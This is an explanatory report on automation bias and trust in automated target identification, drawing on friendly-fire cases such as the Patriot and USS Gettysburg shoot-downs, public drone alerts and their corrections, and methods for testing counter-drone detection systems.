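The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

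*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. The case is a weak example of automation bias, though it is often cited as one, because the crew had so little evidence to weigh against the icon. Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the organisation when its procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

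According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile on 2 April. The battery notified the air-defence coordination centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. If the centre was using the battery's own data, its agreement added no evidence that the track was a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified three shortfalls in the Patriot system's use in the 2003 Iraq war: identification friend or foe (IFF) that performed very poorly, poor links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the conflict. Automatic operation would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

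Of the eleven targets in the board's account, nine were missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the same two mistaken shoot-downs come to about one in 20,000, which makes the system sound very reliable. A crew with a missile icon on its screen needed to know the 18% figure, but training to "trust the system" didn't include it.

The board wanted operators to have more control over a battery's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for IFF repairs and safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004, the ministry was carrying out the British recommendations. The US Army changed Patriot hardware, software and tactics.

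Giving people more control does not guarantee better decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of trusting the system too little, because the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's system.

### Friendly fire since 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornet jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for one of those missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

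The Navy's investigators found that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and that the people on duty did not know it was not working. Link 16, a network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and marked the two jets "unknown". *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) quotes the investigators' description of the underlying mistake as an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. After a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes.

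In this case, misplaced trust led operators to treat missing information as evidence. Suppose that 1% of friendly jets fail to answer an IFF query from working equipment, and that missiles never answer. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. But if there is an even chance that the ship's equipment is broken and can't register any replies, a friendly jet has about a 50% chance of seeming silent, and a missing reply is only about twice as likely from a missile. A screen that shows "no reply" should therefore also show when the equipment last received a reply from a known friendly aircraft.

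The investigators held the captain responsible because the decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". That makes the Gettysburg a better example of automation bias than the Tornado, although the captain's team had failed to bring that information together.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It leaves out the IFF faults, which a Navy officer told TWZ were not limited to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its ships' combat system and started 15 training initiatives.

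On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets during Iranian air attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shoot-downs to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later relayed reports from unnamed sources, which officials had not confirmed, that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. Neither explanation shows whether anyone trusted a faulty identification.

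### Who follows bad advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

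People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

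The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it seems, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The estimate for experts also rests on only the 25 participants who answered both questions on AI correctly. And the study compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned, so it does not show that a short course on AI makes operators more gullible. The result is still a good reason to test operators after such a course.

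The West Point study used the same task and separated right advice from wrong. When participants had AI advice and could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They also got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

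The results for under-trust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. They describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the public's total of 1,592 rounds is very close to what we would expect if Kahn and colleagues had counted every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%, or about 1,580). If so, in many of the "rejections" the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to change their answer.

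### Showing how sure the system is

Operators could trust a system more selectively if they knew when it was likely to be wrong. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with 24 people who used a combat identification aid in a simulator. Like identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, the aid could recognise friendly soldiers only if their transponders worked, so a response of "unknown" could mean an enemy or a friend with broken equipment. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than those who did not. Two years later, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people used reliability information better when the display combined it with the target's identity instead of showing it separately.

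Operators can't tell from a system's overall accuracy which of its answers to doubt. In a 2006 study, McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 flight instructors a neural-network aid that advised them how to handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only its overall accuracy, while the others saw its confidence change during each of 28 simulated approaches. Those who saw the changes stalled less often, were better at judging the aid's accuracy and were more willing to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

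These benefits depend on the system's stated confidence being accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, people relied too much on an overconfident AI system and too little on an underconfident one. Telling participants about the miscalibration reduced over-trust but made them neglect useful advice.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain 15 AI assessments of skin blemishes. Each came with a melanoma score, a separate score for how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. The cases included confident mistakes and contradictory signals, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. Each participant received one of five introductions to the system. One warned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the result, and only that introduction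 reliably affected how closely people's case-by-case judgements matched the AI's performance.

Those judgements did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses. The set of cases people happened to get mattered much more than the introduction. Similarly, an operator who tries a new classifier for one quiet week may form an opinion that mostly reflects that week's objects.

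### Judging first, checking and learning from mistakes

Another remedy is to ask operators for their own judgement before they see the system's. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. Participants in that study gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so operators may resist the procedure or find ways around it. The procedure also takes time, and people may defend a first answer because they have given it. But it produces the record needed to measure trust, even if operators do it for only a sample of tracks.

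Requiring operators to check the system's output addresses the problem more directly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage independent verification. In the chemical-plant experiments described earlier, students who could look at the underlying evidence made far better decisions, except when extra tasks left them too little time. A check can also mislead operators. In the Tornado case, the battery checked IFF, but the check failed without anyone knowing, and its result seemed to confirm the mistaken classification. A required check should use a different source from the original classification, and operators need to know whether that source is working.

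Feedback after each decision helps people learn when to defer to a good system. Wiczorek and Meyer's students sorted products by the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with a system that recommended "pass" or "sort out". One version of the system was better than the students at the task and the other was worse. If false alarms and misses were equally common, their results convert to roughly these shares of correct decisions:

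| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Students with the better system (90% alone) | 84% | 89% |
| Students with the worse system (70% alone) | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students did not reliably do better with the better system than alone. With feedback, they did almost as well as if they had followed it every time. But feedback did not teach them to ignore the worse system, which made their decisions worse than having no system. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they take some of its advice even when the aid is poor and add their own judgement even when that does not help. They recommend combining a person and a system only when the two use different information or methods, and otherwise giving the task to whichever is better.

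Radar operators rarely get such clear feedback. When a jet investigates, they may learn that the alarm was caused by a flock of birds, but nobody sends a jet after most tracks that the system calls harmless. Operators who get feedback only on alarms would learn to distrust alarms, but their trust in the system when it raises no alarm would not change. The random checks needed to test the classifier would also provide the missing feedback, though they would take some flying hours or camera time.

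Training with planted errors prepares operators for failures that are too rare to learn from on duty. Operators need this training more as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those whose diagnostic aid had failed a few times during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The Patriot crew's training lacked this kind of practice.

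Operators can also learn the wrong error rate from planted errors. If one classification in ten is wrong in training but only one in a thousand on duty, they may reject good advice, so instructors should tell them the real rate afterwards. The errors should be planted in a simulator because operators could mistake them for a real attack on a live screen, as NORAD staff did with test data in November 1979.

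How much an operator can check depends on the time available. A crew with one minute can't write down a first judgement and consult several sources, so it relies on its training and on a display that makes faulty equipment obvious. With the twenty minutes that Lithuanian officials had in September 2026, an operator could record a judgement, compare it with the classifier's and ask for a check if the two disagreed.

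### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that research on AI advice focuses too much on whether people trust it correctly. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool's answer, but which path was shorter was the wrong question, because turning back or waiting might have been better than taking either one.

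Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction between "small world" and "large world" problems. In a small world, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want, so they can tell whether advice was right. In a large world, some of these are unknown or change as people think about the problem, and there may be no correct answer against which to judge trust. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people work out their goals and options, instead of offering a single answer to accept or reject.

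Benk and Sokol argue that defining appropriate reliance mathematically, in terms of probabilities and costs, works only once people have settled the costs and options. They concede that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems. Much of air surveillance fits that description. The object over Kuwait, for example, was a Tornado and not a missile, regardless of what anyone wanted, and an operator who could tell when to doubt the icon would have made a better decision.

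The objection is stronger when applied to the decision that follows. When an armed drone from a friendly country crosses Lithuania, even a perfectly trusted classifier can't help officials weigh falling debris against an explosion or notice a safer option they have overlooked. Some protections also work however much anyone trusts the screen. A safe return corridor that kept friendly jets out of the Patriots' line of fire would have protected the Tornado even with a broken transponder and a Patriot crew that believed every icon.

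## Informing leaders and the public, and correcting errors

Even when an operator judges a contact well, the report passes through a duty officer, a crisis centre, a minister's office and the press before most people hear of it. Each tends to shorten it, and the qualification is the easiest part to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it. "Radar contact, possibly a drone" becomes "possible drone" and then "drone". This can happen without anyone being especially careless. If each of the four keeps the qualification 80% of the time, independently of the others, it survives all four retellings only 41% of the time.

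In 2015 Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier had chains of ten people pass along information about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical, in conversation. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people reshaped them to fit what they already believed. Military reports are more formal and probably lose less information, but the Soviet commands that tracked Mathias Rust's plane in 1987 turned a guess into a finding in much the same way.

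A correction does not fully undo the first account. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a cupboard held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas for the fire, though they did so less often if they also read about another possible cause, evidence of arson. "It was a flock of birds" should therefore work better as a correction than "it was not a drone". When nobody knows what the object was, officials have no replacement explanation and may be tempted to offer one anyway.

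### El Paso, February 2026

Late on Tuesday 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, on the Mexican border. The closure was due to last ten days. It extended ten miles in every direction and up to 17,999 feet, and the FAA cited only "special security reasons", according to TWZ's *Claims Swirl Around Government's Response To Cartel Drone Threat* (2026). The FAA reopened the airspace within hours, but medical evacuation flights had already diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

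On Wednesday the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wrote that the FAA and the Pentagon had acted swiftly against a "cartel drone incursion" and that "the threat has been neutralized". But an unnamed US official soon told NPR that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used a Pentagon laser earlier that week to shoot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026).

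The use of the laser is well established. Mark Ditlevson, a senior Pentagon official for homeland defence, testified at a Senate hearing on 26 February that the Pentagon had notified the FAA of its intent to fire (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nominations*, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Jack Reed quoted an FAA warning of "a grave risk of fatalities or permanent injuries" to air travellers. Ditlevson replied that the system was safe, that the two agencies had coordinated for 14 months, and that the law required coordination but not the FAA's approval. When Senator Deb Fischer asked whether the coordination had failed, he answered that "this was not a failure".

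FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated", according to a letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026). The letter also says the FAA closed the airport because the Pentagon had not supplied the data needed to finish a safety assessment of the laser. By that account, the danger was the laser, but anyone who read Duffy's post would have concluded that the airport closed because of drones and reopened because somebody had stopped them.

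What the laser hit is much less certain, because the public accounts contradict one another and rest mostly on unnamed sources:

- Several sources told CBS News that the laser had brought down at least one party balloon. One official also told the network that it had disabled at least one cartel drone, TWZ reports, but not when.
- Fox News heard from one official that the object was a balloon, and from another that cartel drones had crossed the border and that counter-drone measures had been taken.
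- Associated Press' *Lawmakers say U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone* (2026) reports that the firing "did not hit a target".

These accounts could be partly compatible. CBP may have fired more than once, and "did not hit a target" could mean that the beam hit nothing or hit something harmless. Duffy's claim that drones had crossed is also plausible. Local leaders say such flights are common, and Stefano Ritondale, an analyst of cartel violence, told TWZ that these drones had been "extremely aggressive" and had endangered helicopters. But frequent drone flights do not show that this object was a drone.

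Official follow-up has dealt mainly with coordination and safety. When CBS News asked when or how the threat had been eliminated, the Pentagon had nothing to add. Fortune (2026) reports that on 14 February the government was still giving only the cartel explanation. After a classified briefing in March, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the laser did not appear to have served its purpose of countering specific drone threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Demands Federal Agencies Immediately Address Coordination Failures*, 2026). That supports the balloon account, but it is an opposition senator's reading of evidence that the public cannot check. In April the FAA (2026) announced that a joint assessment had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft from the laser, but that finding does not establish what the laser was fired at. In June a House committee backed a demand for a report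 on the cause of the closure (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*, 2026).

Duckworth had asked three inspectors general in March to investigate, and noted that the administration called the incidents classified. Secrecy can protect a new weapon, but it also leaves a doubtful first statement standing. A more careful statement could have avoided the problem:

> Officers fired a laser at an object they believed to be a drone. We have not confirmed what it was. The FAA closed the airspace while it checked the risk to aircraft. Flights can now resume.

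Those sentences would have remained true whether the object was a drone or a balloon. If officials could not mention the laser, they could have said only that the airspace was open and that they were still working out what had happened.

In the second incident, disclosed by members of Congress on 26 February, the military used a laser to shoot down one of CBP's own drones near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from the first site. In her letter, Cantwell blames CBP for not telling the military about its flights. This time the object was a drone, so better classification would not have helped. The report needed an entry stating that no one had checked whether the drone belonged to the U.S. government.

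### Danish airports, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for nearly four hours after reports of large drones nearby. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure so far. Within days, airports in Jutland, in western Denmark, also reported drones, and the government temporarily banned civilian drone flights. Calling the incident an attack implied that there were objects, that they were drones and that somebody had sent them with hostile intent, and each of these claims needed its own evidence.

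Police in Jutland later backed away from their account. *A Rare Drone Common Sense Outbreak, In Denmark* (List, 2026), a post on the electronics site Hackaday, reports that the police now accept that an observation alone is not enough to confirm a drone. List could not confirm what prompted the change, but had heard that drone enthusiasts were looking for ordinary aircraft whose flight paths matched the sightings.

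The revision moves the Jutland sightings from "drone" to "unconfirmed", the category they should have started in. It does not rule out drones over Jutland or settle what people saw at Copenhagen, on the other side of the country. News of the change came about nine months after the sightings, when far fewer people were paying attention.

Reports like these can also multiply without any drones. Once a government announces that drones are in the area, more people look up at night, and an airliner flying towards them can seem to hover. Fifty calls that follow a news bulletin are therefore much weaker evidence than fifty calls from people who had not heard it. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the trade site Dronewatch reviewed about sixty incidents across Europe that autumn and found no published proof of a drone in most of them. Some governments may be withholding proof, so the review does not give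 a false-alarm rate, but it shows that little of the public alarm rested on evidence outsiders could examine.

### Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018 people across Hawaii received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". There was no missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated and published this sequence:

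| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:05 | A supervisor at the state emergency agency starts an unannounced drill by telephone |
| 08:07 | A warning officer sends a real alert |
| 08:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 08:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops retransmission but sends nothing to phones that already have it |
| 08:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
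| 08:27 | Staff decide to send a correction through the alert system |
| 08:45 | Phones receive the correction |

The drill message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the phrase "This is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert reported hearing only the "not a drill" phrase and believing that the attack was real. Colleagues in the same room understood that it was a drill. A single person could send the alert, and the software asked for confirmation in the same way for tests and real warnings.

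The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes but took another 36 minutes to send a correction. Nobody had planned for a false alert. The agency had no correction ready, and staff were unsure whether they needed federal permission to send one through the alert system. The governor later admitted that he had not known the login for his Twitter account. The "cancel" function made things worse because its name suggested a correction, but it did not notify anyone that the danger was over.

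Afterwards the agency required two people to approve every test and every real alert, which makes a false alert less likely. It also prepared a correction that staff could send at once, which reduces how long people are misled if a false alert still goes out. The agency suspended missile drills while it reviewed them, and the commission recommended a clearer separation between test and live systems.

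### Vilnius, 3 October 2026

An alert in Lithuania shows how to end a case when nobody finds anything. Shortly before 10:00 on 3 October 2026, authorities issued a yellow alert, which signals a possible threat, for Vilnius County and Ukmergė. Fighter jets took off and the airspace around Vilnius Airport closed. Radar then lost the unidentified object, and officials cancelled the alert at 10:37, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania cancels air alert after unidentified object disappears from radar* (2026).

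Vilmantas Vitkauskas, the head of the National Crisis Management Centre, said that the object had flown more slowly than drones usually do and that an anomaly or bird migration could have caused the signal. He did not say whether it was a drone or birds, but said that if a drone had crashed, searchers would need to find it. The air force then searched the area where radar had lost contact. Residents had reported a possible drone sound and, in the Molėtai district, a possible fire or explosion. By 12:45 the search had ended with nothing found, and officials had confirmed none of the residents' reports, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania ends search for unidentified airborne object* (2026). The episode affected 12 flights.

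The officials were right to separate the alert from the investigation. An alert should end when people no longer have a reason to act on it, which can happen long before anyone identifies the object. But when the officials cancelled the alert, they said that the object no longer posed a threat, although they knew only that radar had lost it. They could accurately have said, "We no longer see a reason for you to take precautions."

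An unsuccessful search also lowers the probability that the contact was a drone by less than people may assume. Suppose, for illustration, that the contact had a 30% chance of being a drone and that a search finds a crashed drone 60% of the time. The chance that it was a drone and the searchers missed it is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, and the chance that it was not a drone is 70%. After the unsuccessful search, the probability of a drone is therefore 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.70), or about 15%. It is lower if the search was more thorough, and higher if the drone could have flown on below radar coverage.

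A closing notice could fit in a text message:

> The alert ended at 10:37. Radar lost track of an unidentified object before it reached Vilnius, and a search found nothing. The object may have been birds, a radar anomaly or a drone. The case is unresolved. If you find debris, keep away and call 112.

### A procedure for alerts and corrections

These cases suggest a division of authority that a warning centre could adopt in advance:

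| Decision | Who takes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Duty officer, with a second person's approval | The probability passes the threshold for that level |
| Lower or cancel it | Duty officer | People no longer need to take the action it calls for |
| Correct it | Duty officer, who informs superiors afterwards | A stated fact was wrong, or the alert should never have gone out |
| Close the case | A named investigator | Somebody has identified the object, or the search has ended |

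Having a second person confirm an alert takes a few seconds and would probably have stopped the Hawaii alert, since others in the room knew about the drill. For the rare occasions when a duty officer is alone and the object is minutes away, the rules should state how long to wait for a second person before sending the alert. Ministers set the thresholds but do not appear in the table because a minister may be asleep or on a plane, and may also have a political reason to prefer one answer. The officer who can raise an alert must be able to withdraw it without asking anyone more senior, or a known error will stay in force while people wait for approval.

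Each level of command should pass on the original probability unchanged, with its time and source. Anyone who passes it on can add another estimate beside it but not replace it. A minister might then read "30%, radar centre, 02:12" followed by "45%, army command, 02:15, because a neighbour reports drone launches". The minister can see that the second figure depends on the neighbour's report and can ask how good that report is. Software can prevent replacement by locking the original figure. A locked figure can go out of date, so the display should mark it as old once the radar centre has issued a new one.

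The centre should also send each scheduled update on time, even if it has nothing new to report, because silence leaves people to rely on rumours and earlier statements.

A correction has to reach everyone who received the original report, through the same channel. Software can keep a list of recipients and require command posts to acknowledge the correction. Officials who forwarded the report need to forward the correction too, and the press office should both attach it to the original post and publish it in a new one. The message should state what was wrong, what the centre now believes and how it knows. The centre should not send corrections for small changes, such as an estimate moving from 30% to 28%, because readers would soon stop opening them.

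Public records need three outcomes: an identified intruder, an identified harmless cause, and "unresolved". Without the third, officials have to count the Vilnius contact as a drone or a false alarm, even though they have not established either. An agency could abuse this category by calling a case unresolved after shooting down a balloon, so officials who use it should publish what they checked, what they found and what would reopen the case.

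Some officials fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with five experiments on almost 6,000 people, who read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more. None of the readers had to make an urgent decision about their own safety, so the result may not carry over to an emergency. Still, it gives little support to the idea that officials must sound certain to be believed, and the experiments did not measure the trust officials lose when a confident statement turns out to be wrong.

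### Does faster warning leave less time to think?

AI can detect and classify an object sooner than a person can. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), Dennis Phua's commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that this may leave leaders with less time. Software can speed up detection, sorting and the drafting of options, but leaders still have to judge an opponent's intentions, consult allies and consider how their own response will look. They may take precautions before they understand the warning, because precautions require less confidence than a settled interpretation. If the opponent responds to those precautions, perhaps seeing them as preparation for an attack, leaders then have to interpret a situation they partly created.

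Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on a warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can we reverse it if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it rule out later options before we understand what is happening?

Pointing a camera at a contact passes all four tests. An airspace closure is visible but easy to reverse, as the FAA showed in El Paso. A public statement that a threat has been neutralised is harder to take back, even though it involves no weapon.

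The argument is plausible, but Phua gives no case in which AI shortened a leader's time to think. He accepts that the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 do not show that AI will cause similar crises, that delay can be dangerous, and that faster warning can help. Slow interpretation has also failed, as when officials took 38 minutes to decide to send jets after a Ukrainian drone crossed into Lithuania on 18 October 2026.

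Earlier warning gives officials more time to decide if their deadline is the intruder's arrival, but not if it is a fixed time after the warning. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second. Radar detection at 30 kilometres gives ten minutes' warning, and detection at 60 kilometres gives twenty. If officials must act before the drone arrives, they gain ten minutes in which to send a jet or check flight plans. If their rules require a response within five minutes of any warning, they gain no time and have to decide while the drone is still far away. They would also have worse evidence, because at twice the distance the same object returns an echo only a sixteenth as strong. A faster classifier helps less than a longer-range sensor in this example, since cutting the sorting time from one minute to one second saves only 59 seconds.

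Rules should therefore set alert deadlines by counting back from the object's arrival instead of forward from the alarm. The unidentified object in the earlier sample report would reach the city in 7 minutes 20 seconds. If residents need three minutes to reach shelter and an alert takes one minute to reach them, the duty officer has 3 minutes 20 seconds to send it in time. The system can show that time next to the probability, and the officer can use those minutes to check whether the object is a flock of birds.

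## Testing the whole reporting system

A radar, a classifier, a report and an officer can each pass a separate test and still work badly together. Suppose a radar detects 95% of drones, software labels 90% of those correctly, 90% of the resulting reports reach an officer in time, and the officer makes the right decision on 85% of them. If these failures are independent, the warning centre handles only 65% of drones correctly. The true figure may differ because failures can have a common cause, such as heavy bird migration that both confuses the software and overloads the officer. To measure the true figure, testers have to send known objects through the whole chain and record the final decision.

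### Measures for the whole system

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | Alarms without an intruder, divided by days of operation | Quoting a percentage without saying of what |
| Miss rate | Share of intruders that raise no alarm in time to act | Counting only the intruders that somebody happened to find |
| Time to correct identification | Time from entering the monitored area to a correct label that stays in place | Leaving out objects that the system never identified |
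| Calibration in the field | Stated probabilities compared with what the objects turned out to be | Checking only in good weather |
| Correct decisions with and without the system | Share of the same tracks on which officers decide correctly | Reporting the software's accuracy instead |

"False alarm rate" is especially easy to misread because it is used for two different quantities. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a European testing agreement better known as CWA 18150, defines it as the share of alarms that are false. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) gives the same definition in words, but its formula calculates the share of harmless objects that raise an alarm. The paper adds that testers often can't calculate that share because nobody knows the flight paths of all the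 birds. For the border radar in the earlier example, the false alarm rate is 99% by the definition and 1% by the formula.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many drones the testers fly. If they flew 60 past the border radar in a day, it would raise about 57 real alarms and 100 false ones, so 64% would be false instead of the usual 99%. The number of false alarms per day would not change, so it is the better figure to carry over from a trial to daily use.

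Mohamoud and colleagues score a system by the share of a drone's flight time during which it identifies the drone, rather than by counting alarms. A system that identifies a drone for one minute of a ten-minute flight scores 10%, whether that is the first minute or the last. Officers would have nine minutes' warning if it were the first minute but almost none if it were the last. The method therefore also needs its separate measure of time to first detection.

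Comparing officers' decisions with and without the system's report comes closest to testing what the system is for. Testers can replay recorded tracks to officers, who see the report for a random half and only the raw sensor display for the rest. If the report raises correct decisions from 80% to 90%, testers need about 200 decisions in each half for a good chance of detecting the improvement, and more if only a few officers take part. They should also total the errors in each half, weighted by how serious the consequences would be.

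### The COURAGEOUS trials

COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project, developed CWA 18150 so that police forces and other buyers could compare drone detectors. The agreement is a pre-standard, not an official European standard.

Testers choose one of ten scenarios, such as a prison, an airport or a land border, and mark out a monitored area. The system must raise an alarm for every drone inside the area; it may display drones outside the area but should not raise an alarm for them. A script then sets the drone's type, height, speed and route. In one sample script, a multirotor drone flies along a land border at 20 metres a second, 100 metres above sea level.

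Each drone carries a GPS logger, and testers compare its recorded path with the system's tracks. The logger's clock and the system's clock have to agree. If they differ by one second, a drone flying at 20 metres a second will appear 20 metres out of place, and testers would mistake this for a detector error.

CEN also lists ways to make the test harder. Testers can fly behind trees or beside a glass building, bring in a falconer's bird, or run a lawnmower to disturb the microphones. They can also run the test without a drone and count the false alarms. The system can be tested with or without an operator.

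Software converts each result into a score from 0 to 1, then combines the scores using weights that the buyer chooses. The combined score makes products easier to compare, but it can hide a disqualifying fault. Position accuracy, for example, is measured only on drones that the system tracked. A system that misses four drones in five could score 0.2 for detection but still score 1 for accuracy and 1 for continuing to track the drones it finds. With equal weights, its total would be 0.73.

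The project held trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The Greek trial took place at Athens Airport but used the script for an outdoor political rally, so it is weak evidence of how well the detectors would protect an airport. In the maritime border trial described in *COURAGEOUS* (Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber, 2024), the organisers did not rank the systems because they were testing the method. Mohamoud and colleagues processed data from more than 20 systems, but their agreement with the companies keeps the results confidential. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) also withholds performance data as security-sensitive.

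That is a reasonable precaution, since an opponent could use a list of missed drones to choose which ones to fly. But the public evidence therefore supports the method only as a workable procedure and does not show how often any of the detectors failed. The published measures also cover events only up to the alarm. A warning centre could learn much more from the same flights by recording what the report displayed and what the duty officer decided.

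### Trials at American airports

The FAA's early airport tests had discouraging results. Insurance Journal (2018) describes a letter about them that the agency sent to airports that July. Radars designed to track drones failed when the drones hovered, the detection systems produced many false sightings, and heavy radio traffic around airports drowned out some drones' signals.

A much larger programme began in February 2022, according to the FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. In *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, Lyons and Patterson (2024) report 14,772 flights at five airports, with 42 drones and 21 detection technologies. Their 62% "success rate" for detection is the share of technologies that completed the programme (13 of 21), not the share of drones detected. They publish no hit rates or false-alarm rates.

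The FAA planned to use the data to set minimum performance levels, which would give airports a standard to test against without revealing each product's weaknesses. AAAE's *FAA Releases UAS Detection and Mitigation ARC Report* says an advisory committee also recommended minimum standards and test protocols. In April 2025 the agency tested detectors at Cape May, New Jersey, with more than 100 commercial and home-built drones, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. A spokesman told The War Zone that the FAA was extending its tests beyond airports (*FAA Testing Drone Detection Systems In New Jersey*, 2025).

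### What laboratory accuracy fails to predict

The early FAA results illustrate why laboratory results are a poor guide to performance on site. A laboratory test can measure how well a radar detects an unobstructed drone, but it doesn't reproduce the site's radio traffic, birds and buildings. CEN considers such baseline tests useful mainly to manufacturers, and recommends that users test a system where they will operate it. It also found that manufacturers' data sheets generally do not mention the weather during their tests.

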